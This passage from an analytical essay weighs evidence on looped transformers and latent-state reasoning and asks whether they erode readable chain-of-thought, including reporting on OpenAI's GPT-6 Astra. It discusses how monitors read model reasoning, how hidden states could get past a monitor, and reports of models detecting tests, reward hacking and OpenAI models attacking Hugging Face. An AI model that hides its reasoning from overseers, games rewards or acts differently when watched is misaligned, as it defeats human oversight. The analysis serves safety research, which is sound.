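Whether readable reasoning survives, as Fortran did, or is replaced, as Stockfish's hand-written rules were, depends partly on how much capability hidden computation adds for the same resources. Among hidden designs, this gain is easiest to estimate for looped transformers, because several teams have compared them with ordinary models in controlled experiments.

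### Twenty-two layers, used twice

The small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice on each token, so it performs the computation of 44 layers while storing the weights of only 22. Raschka notes that about a quarter of its weights are in the parts that turn tokens into numbers and back, and looping does not reduce these. A version with 44 distinct layers would therefore have about 1.75 times as many weights, rather than twice as many.

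Looping doesn't shrink the cache of results for earlier tokens. Layer 1 receives a different input on the second pass, so it stores different results, and the model keeps both sets. The model's developer, a lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, tried sharing one set between the passes. According to *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), this halved the cache but gave a smaller gain in performance, so the lab kept the sets separate. Separate sets also avoid the extra hidden depth that a shared cache can create.

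Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubles the peak memory attention needs. On a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, processing the prompt in pieces let the model fit 2.7 times as much text. Halloran also had to fix five bugs before the model would run on Apple's chips in standard software, a small example of the extra work an unusual design can require.

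The lab found that two passes gave the best trade-off. More passes brought little further benefit, slowed training substantially and made it less stable. Training with loops from the start also worked much better than adding them to a finished model, so a developer can't count on converting the models it already has. The finished Nanbeige model beat ordinary models with 9 and 12 billion weights on several tests of using software tools, but the lab had also improved its training data, so we can't attribute the whole advantage to the loop.

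### Letting the loop count vary

Some tokens are easier to predict, and a model could save computation by looping less on them. Raschka describes several ways to do this. In the Universal Transformer of 2018, a small trained function gives each token a halting probability after every loop, and the token stops looping once the sum of its probabilities exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with halting probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would stop after the third loop, and a token with a halting probability of 0.95 after the first loop would stop there.

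Mixture-of-Recursions, a design from 2025, uses a router like the one in a mixture of experts. In one version the router initially assigns each token one, two or three passes, and in another it selects which tokens continue before each pass. An ordinary transformer did better at the smallest size tested, 135 million weights. In larger models the looped design matched it and often did better, especially when the training budget was small.

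Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) used a simpler rule, which needs no extra training. After each loop, the software checks how much the model's prediction for the next token has changed, and stops when the change falls below a threshold. Suppose there are two candidate tokens, and their probabilities go from 70 and 30 percent to 90 and 10, then to 91 and 9. The KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, is about 0.12 for the first change and about 0.0006 for the second, so a threshold of 0.001 would stop the loop after the second change.

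Letting the number of loops vary between tokens complicates the cache. If an earlier token stopped after two loops, a later token on its fourth loop has no fourth-loop results from that earlier token to use. A comment quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives this as a reason why variable looping is seldom worth the trouble. Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, has a learned rule for exiting early, but the released software runs all four loops and then picks an output.

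### Why training stays parallel

A looped transformer can still train on every position of a text at once. The chips run every token through the first pass together, then every token through the second. The second pass on token 100 needs first-pass results for tokens 1 to 100, which are all available by then, so it doesn't have to wait for the model to finish token 99.

For a text of 4,096 tokens, a model that runs 22 layers twice needs 44 sequential layer steps. If processing each token required the previous token's final hidden state, the same 22 layers would need 22 × 4,096 = 90,112 sequential steps. Looped transformers avoid this long chain of steps, which held back recurrent networks.

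The loops still take time, because training sends corrections back through every pass. The model answers users one token at a time, and each token takes twice as many steps as in a 22-layer model without a loop.

### Early gains that came with extra computation

Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers, four shared layers that loop, and two closing layers. At the start of every loop, the shared layers also receive the output of the opening layers, which keeps the input available throughout. The number of loops varied at random during training, with an average of 32. Users can choose the number when they run the model, such as 8, 32 or 64.

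The benefit of looping depended on the task. Raschka reports that scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levelled off after about eight loops, while scores in school mathematics and programming kept improving beyond that. Raschka also describes an experiment in which looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its answers to mathematics problems with several steps. This may explain the difference, since a model needs weights to store facts but may need only more steps to do a calculation.

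Ouro, a model with 2.6 billion weights, applies its 48 layers four times and matched much larger models on reasoning tests. But four loops take about four times the computation of one, so comparisons at equal size can't show whether a developer should spend its money on loops. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fair comparison for Ouro would be a model with about 10.4 billion weights, and for Geiping's model at 32 loops, one with 112 billion.

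One team that did hold computation equal, Schwethelm and colleagues, found that looping lost. For ordinary dense models they fitted the formula

effective weights = *N*₁ + *r*^0.46 × *N*₂

where *N*₁ is the number of weights used once, *N*₂ is the number in the looped part and *r* is the number of loops. Two loops make the looped part worth 1.38 times its actual size, for twice the computation. Four make it worth 1.89 times its size, for four times the computation. A developer who could afford the extra computation would do better to add distinct layers.

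### Comparisons at equal cost

In *SMELT*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified a possible flaw in that result. Adding loops to a dense model while keeping computation fixed means removing weights, so the looped model may have performed worse because it could store less. A mixture of experts avoids this problem because extra experts add weights without adding much computation per token.

The team, from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two smaller groups, therefore kept computation per token, total weights and cache size nearly equal between the ordinary and looped models. In one pair, the ordinary model had 12 layers. The looped model ran its middle six layers twice, so each token went through 18 layers of computation. To compensate, the team shortened each token's hidden state from 1,280 numbers to 1,056, then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the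 lost weights. The two models ended up within 3 percent of each other in computation, 1 percent in weights and 4 percent in cache size.

The team trained such pairs at four sizes, up to 54 billion weights (leaving out the token tables), and at four levels of sparsity. The looped model predicted text better at every size and level. To turn this into a saving, the team fitted a curve to each design, showing the lowest prediction error it could reach with a given amount of training computation, and calculated

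saving = 1 − (computation the looped model needs) / (computation the ordinary model needs for the same error)

| Training computation for the looped model | 85 percent sparse | 95 percent sparse | 97 percent sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations | 10.0 percent | 7.8 percent | 6.8 percent |
| 10²¹ operations | 18.0 percent | 15.8 percent | 14.7 percent |
| 10²² operations (extrapolated) | 23.5 percent | 20.9 percent | 19.6 percent |

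The published range of 6.8 to 18 percent covers the first two rows and is not a margin of error. The margins of error are wide; the 14.7 percent figure, for example, could be anywhere from 8 to 25 percent. The gain was largest for computer code, at about 20 percent. Benchmark scores improved somewhat more than expected from the drop in prediction error.

Leading companies train models with far more compute than the SMELT experiments used. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 17,000 times as much as the largest of them. The saving seems to grow with scale, but the early formula for sparse models predicted the opposite of the true trend because one setting was held fixed, so extrapolating this far is unreliable. Wang and colleagues also compared models at equal amounts of arithmetic, not equal running time, and they say that repeated layers might run less efficiently on real hardware.

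Gao and colleagues, at IQuest Research, matched training time instead. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights, uses 2 billion per token, and runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. Storing fewer layers left memory free on each chip, which the team used to process twice as many examples at once. This made the chips more efficient, and the team used the time saved to train a wider model. Loopie did about 42 percent more arithmetic per token than an ordinary model with 30 billion weights, in about the same training time. It trailed that model for the first 600 billion tokens, then stayed ahead until the test ended at 800 billion.

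Loopie's advantage therefore comes partly from a shortage of memory on the chips, and a developer with different hardware might not get it. Both studies still favor looping, as does another matched study that Wang and colleagues list, which used models with 3 and 9 billion weights. A fourth study found that a looped sparse model beat a dense one but did worse than an ordinary sparse one. On this evidence, looping probably gives a modest gain when the developer designs the whole model around it.

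### The press figure of 50 to 90 percent

Kahn wrote in a news article that studies had shown looped transformers matching standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, but named no study. That would mean a gain of two to ten times, compared with 1.22 times for a saving of 18 percent.

The likeliest explanation is a confusion between weights and computation. A model that runs all its layers *R* times stores 1/*R* as many layer weights as an ordinary model of the same working depth, so it saves

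1 − 1/*R*

of them. Two loops save 50 percent, four save 75 percent and ten save 90 percent, which covers the press range. The arithmetic per token stays the same. Some real savings in computation are possible if easy tokens stop early or the model writes fewer tokens, but none of the matched experiments found anything close to 50 percent.

*Looped Transformers* (2026), a review of the field, reports each result with its baseline and the resources held equal, but doesn't rank the designs. For a forecast about companies that already buy as much computing power as they can, the relevant gain is the one measured with computing power held equal. That gain is much smaller than the 2.5-fold speed-up from the Switch Transformer, a sparse network, and the industry still took years to adopt sparse networks.

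### Do more loops keep helping?

As looped models have grown, their loop counts have fallen, from an average of 32 in Geiping's model to four in Ouro and two in Loopie and SMELT. Wang and colleagues tested one to four passes in a family of small models, using equal compute. Two passes gave the lowest error, because fitting a third or fourth into the same compute made the model too narrow. Gao and colleagues also found that the benefit of another loop fell quickly after the second.

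The second pass also seems to refine the first more than it takes a new step. Wang and colleagues found that more than half of the eight tokens an attention head weighted most heavily were the same on both passes. In a bracket-matching task, 60 percent of one head's attention went to a marker at the start of the text on the first pass, and 24 percent went to the worked examples that held the answer. On the second pass, those shares were 2 and 85 percent. Doubling the depth this way may therefore less than double the amount of hidden reasoning.

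The best evidence for more loops came in October from *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which first showed how badly plain looping can fail. A sparse model with about 350 million weights had a perplexity of 20 without loops, 24 with three and over 1,300 with six, which means training had collapsed. The hidden states grew larger with each loop until training became unstable, and the routers kept choosing the same experts, so the later loops added little.

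The team scaled down each layer's contribution, fed the original input back in at every loop, and gave each loop its own routers. With these changes, a model with 700 million weights did best at five loops for nearly the same arithmetic:

| Loops | Experts used per token in each layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 18.36 |
| 2 | 12 | 17.37 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.91 |
| 4 | 5 | 16.58 |
| 5 | 4 | 16.54 |
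| 6 | 3 | 16.57 |

The comparison probably favours looping. The unlooped model used 26 of its 80 experts on every token, a much larger share than leading sparse models use, so some of its computation may have been wasted. The team also matched the models only on arithmetic, which leaves out the extra cache that extra loops need. Even so, looping raised average accuracy on seven tests by only 0.7 points. When the team stopped holding computation equal, a model with 1.7 billion weights improved up to nine loops and got slightly worse at twelve.

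Two loops may not always be the best number, since other fixes may raise the limit. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) proposes giving each loop a small set of extra weights, because later loops process different inputs from the first and the same weights may not suit both.

The case for looping also depends on the cost of running the model. Gao and colleagues accept that more loops could be useful where computation is cheap when the model answers. The Astra essay suggests that looping may become more worthwhile as companies spend more on reinforcement learning and less on initial training. But the same computation could be used for written reasoning instead. A 60-layer model that loops ten times does about as much arithmetic on one token as it would do to write ten tokens without looping. It will therefore cost more to run unless looping lets it solve problems with about a tenth as many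 tokens.

A high loop count also doesn't imply great depth, because the models with many loops have few layers. The next table counts the layers that each token passes through:

| Model | Distinct layers | Loops | Layers of work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | None | 126 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | None | 94 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| SMELT, largest | 30 | 2, middle half only | 45 |
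| Loopie, 20 billion weights | 27 | 2 | 54 |
| He and colleagues, 1.7 billion weights | 15 | 9 | 135 |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion weights | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 8 | 64, middle four only | 260 |

The threshold for the middle outcome is ten times the depth of a 60-layer model, or about 600 layers of computation. None of these models reaches half of that. A 60-layer model that looped only its middle half, as SMELT does, would need 19 loops to reach 600.

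### What The Information reported about Astra

On 1 September 2026, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the company had built the model with recurrent depth, another name for looping. Hashim writes that the claim came from an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". The article, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, said that the technique improved performance but would make the model reveal less of its thinking. According to the Astra essay, the article also compared the method to Geiping's and said that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought readable.

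Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo responded with expletives. A few hours later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Other researchers who have worked on monitoring, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, made similar statements.

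It is unclear whether OpenAI has confirmed that it uses looping. Kahn reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which would imply that it uses some. But Pachocki does not mention looping in the statement as several of the articles quote it. Hashim observed only that Pachocki did not deny it, and OpenAI answered Hashim's questions by pointing to the post. Raschka found no official confirmation.

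| Claim about Astra | Where it comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a looped transformer | Anonymous source in The Information | Likely; Pachocki did not deny it |
| OpenAI has limited the looping | The Information; Kahn's account of what OpenAI researchers said | Fits Pachocki's statement |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, in public | OpenAI's official position; outsiders can't check it |
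| It has three or four loops | The Astra essay | A guess from Pachocki's figure |

In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind. The public instead learned of this one from a leak.

### What a factor of two leaves open

Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 had 100 layers. A factor of two would then allow Astra up to 200 layers of work per token. That could mean 50 layers run four times, 100 layers run twice or, as Raschka notes, 200 ordinary layers with no loop. It would not allow 50 layers run 20 times. If Pachocki's figure covers the whole path between written tokens, it also excludes a hidden state that keeps passing from one token to the next, because the depth would then grow with the length of the text.

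The statement covers OpenAI's "present frontier models", so it makes no promise about later ones. It also doesn't settle the three questions that Greenblatt asked in reply:

- Could OpenAI run Astra with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, and get better results?
- Is Astra unusually good at reasoning without writing anything down, or at getting past a monitor?
- Does the new design make it natural to increase depth greatly in the next model?

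The first question matters because operators of Geiping's model can choose 64 loops, although it rarely saw that many in training. An ordinary model can't become deeper after training, and a very deep one is slow and expensive to train from the start. The Astra essay therefore suggests that a looped model is the likelier route to very large depth, if large loop counts turn out to be practical. That is in doubt, because the essay's AI-written literature summary says that another looped design became unpredictable beyond the number of loops it had trained on.

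Raschka considers looping a "tiny architectural tweak" and thinks better training and data explain most of Astra's performance. Reusing layers does not suppress the written reasoning. At most, a model that does more work per token may need fewer tokens, and the same is true of larger ordinary models. Raschka points out that OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80 percent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, and few people worry that Sol's reasoning is much less readable because it uses fewer tokens.

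Raschka's argument holds for two models of equal depth, and the Astra essay's author agrees on this point. Many of the critics worried more about the precedent. Several safety experts told Kahn they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Kokotajlo made the same point to Pachocki. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, called OpenAI's move "potentially reckless", because investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face.

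In September, Pachocki said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting weaker for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes. A November paper by Pachocki and colleagues qualifies this by listing some architectural changes among the things that improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Outside OpenAI, ByteDance is the large company with the most visible interest in looped transformers. It built Ouro and contributed to SMELT, and its published work so far uses two to four loops.

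### The outcome this evidence favours

The evidence on looping favours the 2030 outcome in which reasoning stays readable and hidden depth stays near today's level, out of the three considered. The gain at equal compute is large enough that several developers will probably adopt two or more loops, but hidden depth would still be well below ten times today's level, and models would still write out their long reasoning. The middle outcome remains possible, mostly because a developer could increase the number of loops after training for customers willing to pay for answers to harder problems. Looping alone is unlikely to hide most long reasoning, since a model would need thousands of loops on a single token to replace a chain of thought of several thousand tokens.

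Some findings would change this estimate. The most telling would be an experiment at equal compute, on a scale much closer to that of leading companies, in which the best number of loops kept rising with model size. A commercial model that scored higher on hard problems when set to use more loops, without writing longer reasoning, would also count. So would a sudden jump in the length of tasks that models can do without writing anything down, especially if ordinary growth in size could not explain it. The clearest sign would be a developer disclosing that depth had increased several-fold from one model to the next.

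## Estimating the gain from replacing text with hidden states

A looped transformer still has to put its conclusions into words before its first layer can use them at the next token. Designs that pass the hidden state from one step to the next remove that requirement, and their supporters expect a much larger gain as a result.

### The information argument

Supporters of hidden reasoning start from how little information a written token can carry. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so each token can carry about 17 bits. The model's hidden state has 1,536 numbers and, at 16 bits per number, takes up 24,576 bits, nearly 1,500 times as much as the token. This ratio does not by itself show that written reasoning throws away almost everything the model has worked out.

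Most of what the model doesn't write out, however, remains in the cache, where later tokens can read it. It can't return to the lower layers, and as Wang and colleagues point out, the model doesn't cache the top layer's output at all. Feeding the hidden state back runs unwritten results through all the layers again, which is useful but doesn't multiply the model's memory by 1,500.

A hidden step also takes about as much computation as a written one, because each needs a forward pass. The design is more efficient only if the model needs fewer steps or gets better answers from the same number.

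Tokens have an advantage similar to the one von Neumann saw in digital machines. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes choosing a token as a reset that removes any noise too small to change the choice. A hidden state carries its noise into the next step, so errors build up even if no step enlarges them. The reset can't correct a wrong token, but it keeps the model's inputs within the set used in training.

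The 1,500-fold ratio therefore says almost nothing about the size of the gain, which has to come from experiments.

### Coconut, stage by stage

The continuous-thought design that most later work builds on is Coconut, from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The team, mostly at Meta, started with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and replaced its written reasoning a little at a time. For logic puzzles the stages were:

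1. Train the model on questions with complete written solutions.
2. Delete the first written step and put one continuous thought in its place, between markers that open and close the hidden mode. Train the model to predict the rest of the text.
3. Replace the first two steps with two thoughts, then three with three, until all six steps are gone.

The team used two thoughts per step and fewer stages for school mathematics. In both cases, training scored only the remaining text, so the thoughts had to help with what came after the deleted words but didn't have to reproduce them.

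The team tested Coconut on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on ProsQA, puzzles about which invented category something belongs to. These are the percentages of correct answers, including the team's own control experiments:

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's stages, with filler tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
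| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Continuous thoughts without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |

People who argue for hidden reasoning usually cite ProsQA, where continuous thoughts scored 97.0 and written reasoning scored 77.5. But filler tokens, which carry no hidden state forward, did almost as well, so nearly all of that gain came from the staged training. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts scored 10 points above filler tokens but almost 9 below written reasoning, though they used a third as many tokens as written reasoning.

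Hao and colleagues thought Coconut did well on ProsQA because a continuous thought can hold several possible paths at once, while a written step follows only one. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) develops this theory and reports that, in three training runs, the thoughts matched categories the model could reach much more closely than those it couldn't.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested whether a model's answers depended on its hidden reasoning by cutting that reasoning short and making the model answer. On ProsQA and a similar set of puzzles, the answers hardly ever changed, even with no hidden reasoning. They then trained models on the same data to answer directly, with written reasoning, or with hidden reasoning. On the puzzles, hidden reasoning and direct answers scored within 0.4 points of each other. On school mathematics,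 written reasoning beat hidden reasoning by 3.5 to 29 points. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. It found signs of models following several paths at once only in models trained from scratch, while models adapted from existing ones used shortcuts.

### What happened in larger models

Dilgren and Wiegreffe replicated Coconut's original results with GPT-2, scoring 33.1 percent on GSM8K and 98.0 percent on ProsQA. Moving to larger models has gone less well. With a Llama model of about a billion weights, they scored 35.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 45.3 percent in an earlier paper and 59.4 percent for written reasoning.

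*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap, using Coconut as a baseline for its own design. On MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, Coconut scored 37 points below ordinary text training in a model with 4 billion weights, 27 points below at 8 billion and 23 at 14 billion. These may not be Coconut's best possible scores, since a team has little reason to tune a rival's method carefully. The gap also shrank as the models grew, but it was still very large at 14 billion weights.

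A later method, CODI, came closer to the accuracy of written reasoning. It trains a model that reasons in hidden states alongside one that reasons in text, and makes their internal states more similar at chosen points. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests with GPT-2, CODI scored 42.2 percent on GSM8K, against 41.6 for written reasoning, and used 12 tokens instead of 31. With the larger Llama model, it scored slightly lower than written reasoning, 56.0 percent against 59.4.

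Adding more hidden steps has had mixed results. Coconut improved steadily as the number of thoughts per written step rose from zero to two. In *TAC-CoT* (2026), a model with half a billion weights improved from 42.0 to 44.9 percent with one thought per segment of reasoning, but only to 45.4 percent with three.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang and colleagues, at Microsoft, Johns Hopkins and Princeton, kept the written tokens and passed the hidden state along with them. At each step their model samples a token as usual, then multiplies each number in the previous top-layer state by a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the token, and feeds the result to the first layer. The text stays complete, and generation is only 2.3 percent slower.

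The team trained versions with a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. This table compares the most heavily trained version with ordinary models of the same size, after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests:

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
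| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 50.0 | 46.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 41.9 | 41.4 |

The full-bandwidth model scored higher than the trillion-token model in mathematics and lower in programming. Its training used as much computation as an ordinary run on 600 billion tokens, so at best it saved about 40 percent. The team's overall claim is more modest, that the design matches or approaches ordinary models trained on roughly 1.5 times as much text. Since its training used 1.28 to 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same text, that would leave little or no saving in training. The benefit would be a somewhat better model from the same text, with almost the same computation per answer. Small models trained on this much text also improve slowly, so even 2.5 times as much text added only one to five points to the ordinary model's scores.

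Shorter reasoning would be worth more to a company that serves millions of users. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base model often wrote shorter solutions when it used the hidden channel. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning or when the prompt contained examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was copying the wordy style of solutions written by ordinary models, and that training it on its own solutions might keep them short, but they haven't tested this.

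The design belongs under the middle outcome for 2030, because its hidden channel gets longer with every token. The team acknowledges that this makes monitoring harder.

### Agents that switch between text and hidden states

Zou and colleagues went further and let the model stop writing. They adapted Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights to work as agents, which use tools such as a search engine. The model enters a hidden mode by writing a special token. A small added network then converts each top-layer state into the next input, until that input is closer to an end marker than to any other token. Tool calls and final answers stay in text.

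The hybrid agent with 14 billion weights scored 88.2 percent on MATH500, against 87.4 for the better of two agents trained by reinforcement learning to reason only in text. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 45.8 against 43.3. Both leads are within the reported margin of error for mathematics, nearly 4 points. The lead was larger on WebWalker, a test of finding information on websites, at 49.5 against 40.5. Some of the advantage on tasks with tools may have come from a reward for using both available tools. Without that reward, the 8-billion-weight hybrid's score on GAIA, a test for general assistants, fell from 43.7 to 38.8, the same as the best text agent of that size.

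The gain in efficiency was clearer:

| Measure, across the three sizes | Gain over text agents |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 35.5 to 54.7 percent fewer |
| Speed | 1.8 to 2.6 times faster |
| Estimated cost of computation | 2.7 to 3.7 times lower |

The compute estimate leaves out reading the prompt, attention over long contexts and running the tools. It is also hard to reconcile with the token counts. If hidden steps are counted as tokens and each takes about as much compute as a text token, cutting tokens by 35 to 55 percent should reduce compute by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2. A roughly twofold gain seems the safer estimate.

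Hidden states may account for little of even that saving. When the team replaced every hidden thought with the embedding of the nearest ordinary token, accuracy on MATH500 fell by only 2 points for the model with 8 billion weights and 1 point for the one with 14 billion. Replacing the thoughts with random tokens cut accuracy roughly in half, so the thoughts mattered, but nearly all of their useful content could have fitted into tokens. The saving therefore seems to come mainly from taking fewer steps. A model trained to write in terse notes might save about as much, but the team didn't include one in its baselines.

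These results suggest a gain between nothing and a factor of two, mostly in the cost of answers. The upper end would be close to the 2.5-fold speed-up that first drew attention to sparse models. But the largest model in these studies has only 14 billion weights, while the sparse models that leading developers release have hundreds of billions.

### The cost of switching

Developers must solve four problems before they can train such models at scale, and work from 2025 and 2026 has made some progress on each.

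Hidden states have to be computed in order. Coconut needs a separate forward pass for every thought, plus one more for the text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) measured training time growing in proportion to the number of recurrent steps, and avoided this by supplying the correct intermediate states from text. Wang and colleagues approximate the whole sequence by running the full text through the model once, shifting every hidden state one place to the right, and running the text again with those states added. Three passes were usually enough. They used this method only in the last quarter of training, so a developer could begin with an ordinary model. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* likewise updates all the thoughts together in each round. Sequential computation is a much smaller obstacle than it was, although every extra pass still takes as much compute as the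 first.

Models have no examples of hidden reasoning to learn from, and Coconut's failure without its training stages shows how much this matters. Researchers have responded by using text to train hidden reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that CODI has a teacher that reasons in words, and Zou and colleagues converted 54,000 written solutions into hybrid ones. The full-bandwidth transformer needs no solutions because it learns from ordinary documents. Training on text works, but it also teaches the model to think in something close to words, which limits how much it can gain from replacing them.

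Training signals become unstable over long chains. To improve an early thought, training has to trace its effect through every later one. Over 100 steps, a signal that shrinks by a tenth at each step falls to about 0.003 percent of its original size, and one that grows by a tenth at each step increases almost 14,000-fold. The usual solution is to trace the effect through only a few steps. Even then, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained with one or two passes broke down when the feedback ran for longer. Using three passes in 3 percent of batches fixed this in a run on 200 billion tokens but not in one on 400 billion, which needed more. They don't know exactly why three passes work, so a developer with a much larger model would be taking a risk.

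The usual reinforcement learning methods let a model try several solutions, then make the choices in the better ones more likely. To do so, they compare each choice's probability before and after an update. A token that goes from 20 to 30 percent has a ratio of 1.5. A hidden state has no such probability, because the model computes it rather than drawing it from a list. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reported in February that reinforcement learning had not brought substantial gains to latent reasoning models. *SLPO* (2026) lists several attempts to get around this problem, such as drawing blends of tokens, but notes that they don't carry over to models that simply feed back the hidden state.

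In October, Zou and colleagues offered a simple answer. Once the earlier text is fixed, so is each hidden thought, and its probability is 1. The probability of a whole solution is then the product of the probabilities of its written tokens alone:

P(solution) = P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token *n*)

Each token's probability depends on everything before it, including the hidden thoughts, which the software records and replays during the update. With this method, the 14-billion-weight agent's score on MATH500 rose from 84.2 to 88.2 percent, about as much as the text agent's. But the model can explore different hidden thoughts only by first writing different words.

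### More reinforcement learning

The Astra essay predicts that companies will devote a growing share of training to reinforcement learning, which would make hidden reasoning more attractive. Much of written text's advantage in training comes from parallel processing, but during reinforcement learning a model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway. The lack of hidden thoughts to imitate also matters less, because the reward depends on the answer.

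Some evidence suggests that such training favours hidden reasoning once it is available. Zou and colleagues gave no reward for using either mode, yet their largest agent did more of its work in hidden states as training went on. That agent trained on only about 13,000 examples, far fewer than a leading developer would use. Longer training might increase the shift, or it might expose a build-up of errors that does not show in short chains. Wang and colleagues have suggested ways to apply reinforcement learning to their design but have not tried them.

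So the difficulty of training is a weaker reason to expect text to last than it was when the Aether essay listed it among the main obstacles. But no one has yet demonstrated training with hidden states on a large model, and the gain so far is too small to justify paying for a demonstration.

### Can people read the hidden thoughts?

If people could translate hidden states reliably, developers would give up less by replacing text with them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for known solutions in the hidden thoughts of Coconut and CODI. For each thought, they listed the ten tokens that the model's output layer ranked highest. One problem was to find the total time someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution calculates 30 and 40, then adds them to get 70. All three numbers appeared at the top of the lists, in that order.

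They found a complete correct solution in 65 to 93 percent of the problems that the models answered correctly. Solutions borrowed from other problems turned up only 2 to 8 percent of the time, so the matches weren't due to chance. However, the search also accepted numbers that appeared only in the question. Excluding those numbers lowered the rate to between 8 and 17 percent for three of the four models. Those models seem to store results but not the numbers they combined to get them.

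A monitor would not know the solution in advance, so the researchers also tried to reconstruct one from the thoughts alone. They guessed which calculation produced each number, changed a figure in the question, and checked whether the number changed as it would if the guess were right. For Coconut on GPT-2, this method recovered a solution for 93 percent of correct answers when only one of three checks had to succeed, and for 67 percent when all three did. It worked much less often on wrong answers, which a monitor would most want to understand. With the larger Llama model, Coconut's recovery rate fell by up to 49 points, while CODI's barely changed.

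*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also recovered written steps from hidden ones, using a simple linear calculation. The decoder in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) got the mathematics right but sometimes got details wrong, writing "Ethan" for "Eliza" or miles for metres. Such errors are harmless in a school problem, but a monitor checking whom an agent planned to email would need the right name. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) adds that a readable pattern is weak evidence of how a model reasons if a version with no hidden feedback produces the same pattern. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also caution that their evidence doesn't prove the models used the solutions they found.

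The more basic difficulty is that all these models learned from written reasoning, which probably explains why their thoughts resemble it. Zou's hybrid agent is the clearest example. Its thoughts are so close to ordinary tokens that they are easy to translate, and little would be lost by writing them down. A model that used its hidden state much more fully would have more to gain from giving up text, but its thoughts would probably be much harder to put into words.

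## Estimating what readable reasoning is worth to those who choose the design

On present evidence, a developer that replaced readable reasoning with hidden states would save between nothing and half the cost of its answers. The value of the readable reasoning it would lose is harder to estimate, because nobody buys it separately.

### Who benefits

Readable reasoning most directly benefits the developer's own researchers. It can often show them why a model gave a wrong answer. It can also help them catch reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task as intended. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reasoning can also reveal whether a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The developer keeps nearly all of this benefit, since it leads to better models.

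Safety teams use automated monitors, usually other language models, to read a model's reasoning and actions as it works and to alert staff. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended this monitoring to all of the model's tool use, including work for customers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the compute cost as "significant" but gives no figure. That spending is the clearest sign that a developer values monitoring, but only part of it pays for readable reasoning, because the monitors also read actions.

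Other people see less of the reasoning, and how much they see depends on the company. Customers see summaries at best. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning for two days and found mentions of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo couldn't make the same comparison for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to that model's reasoning.

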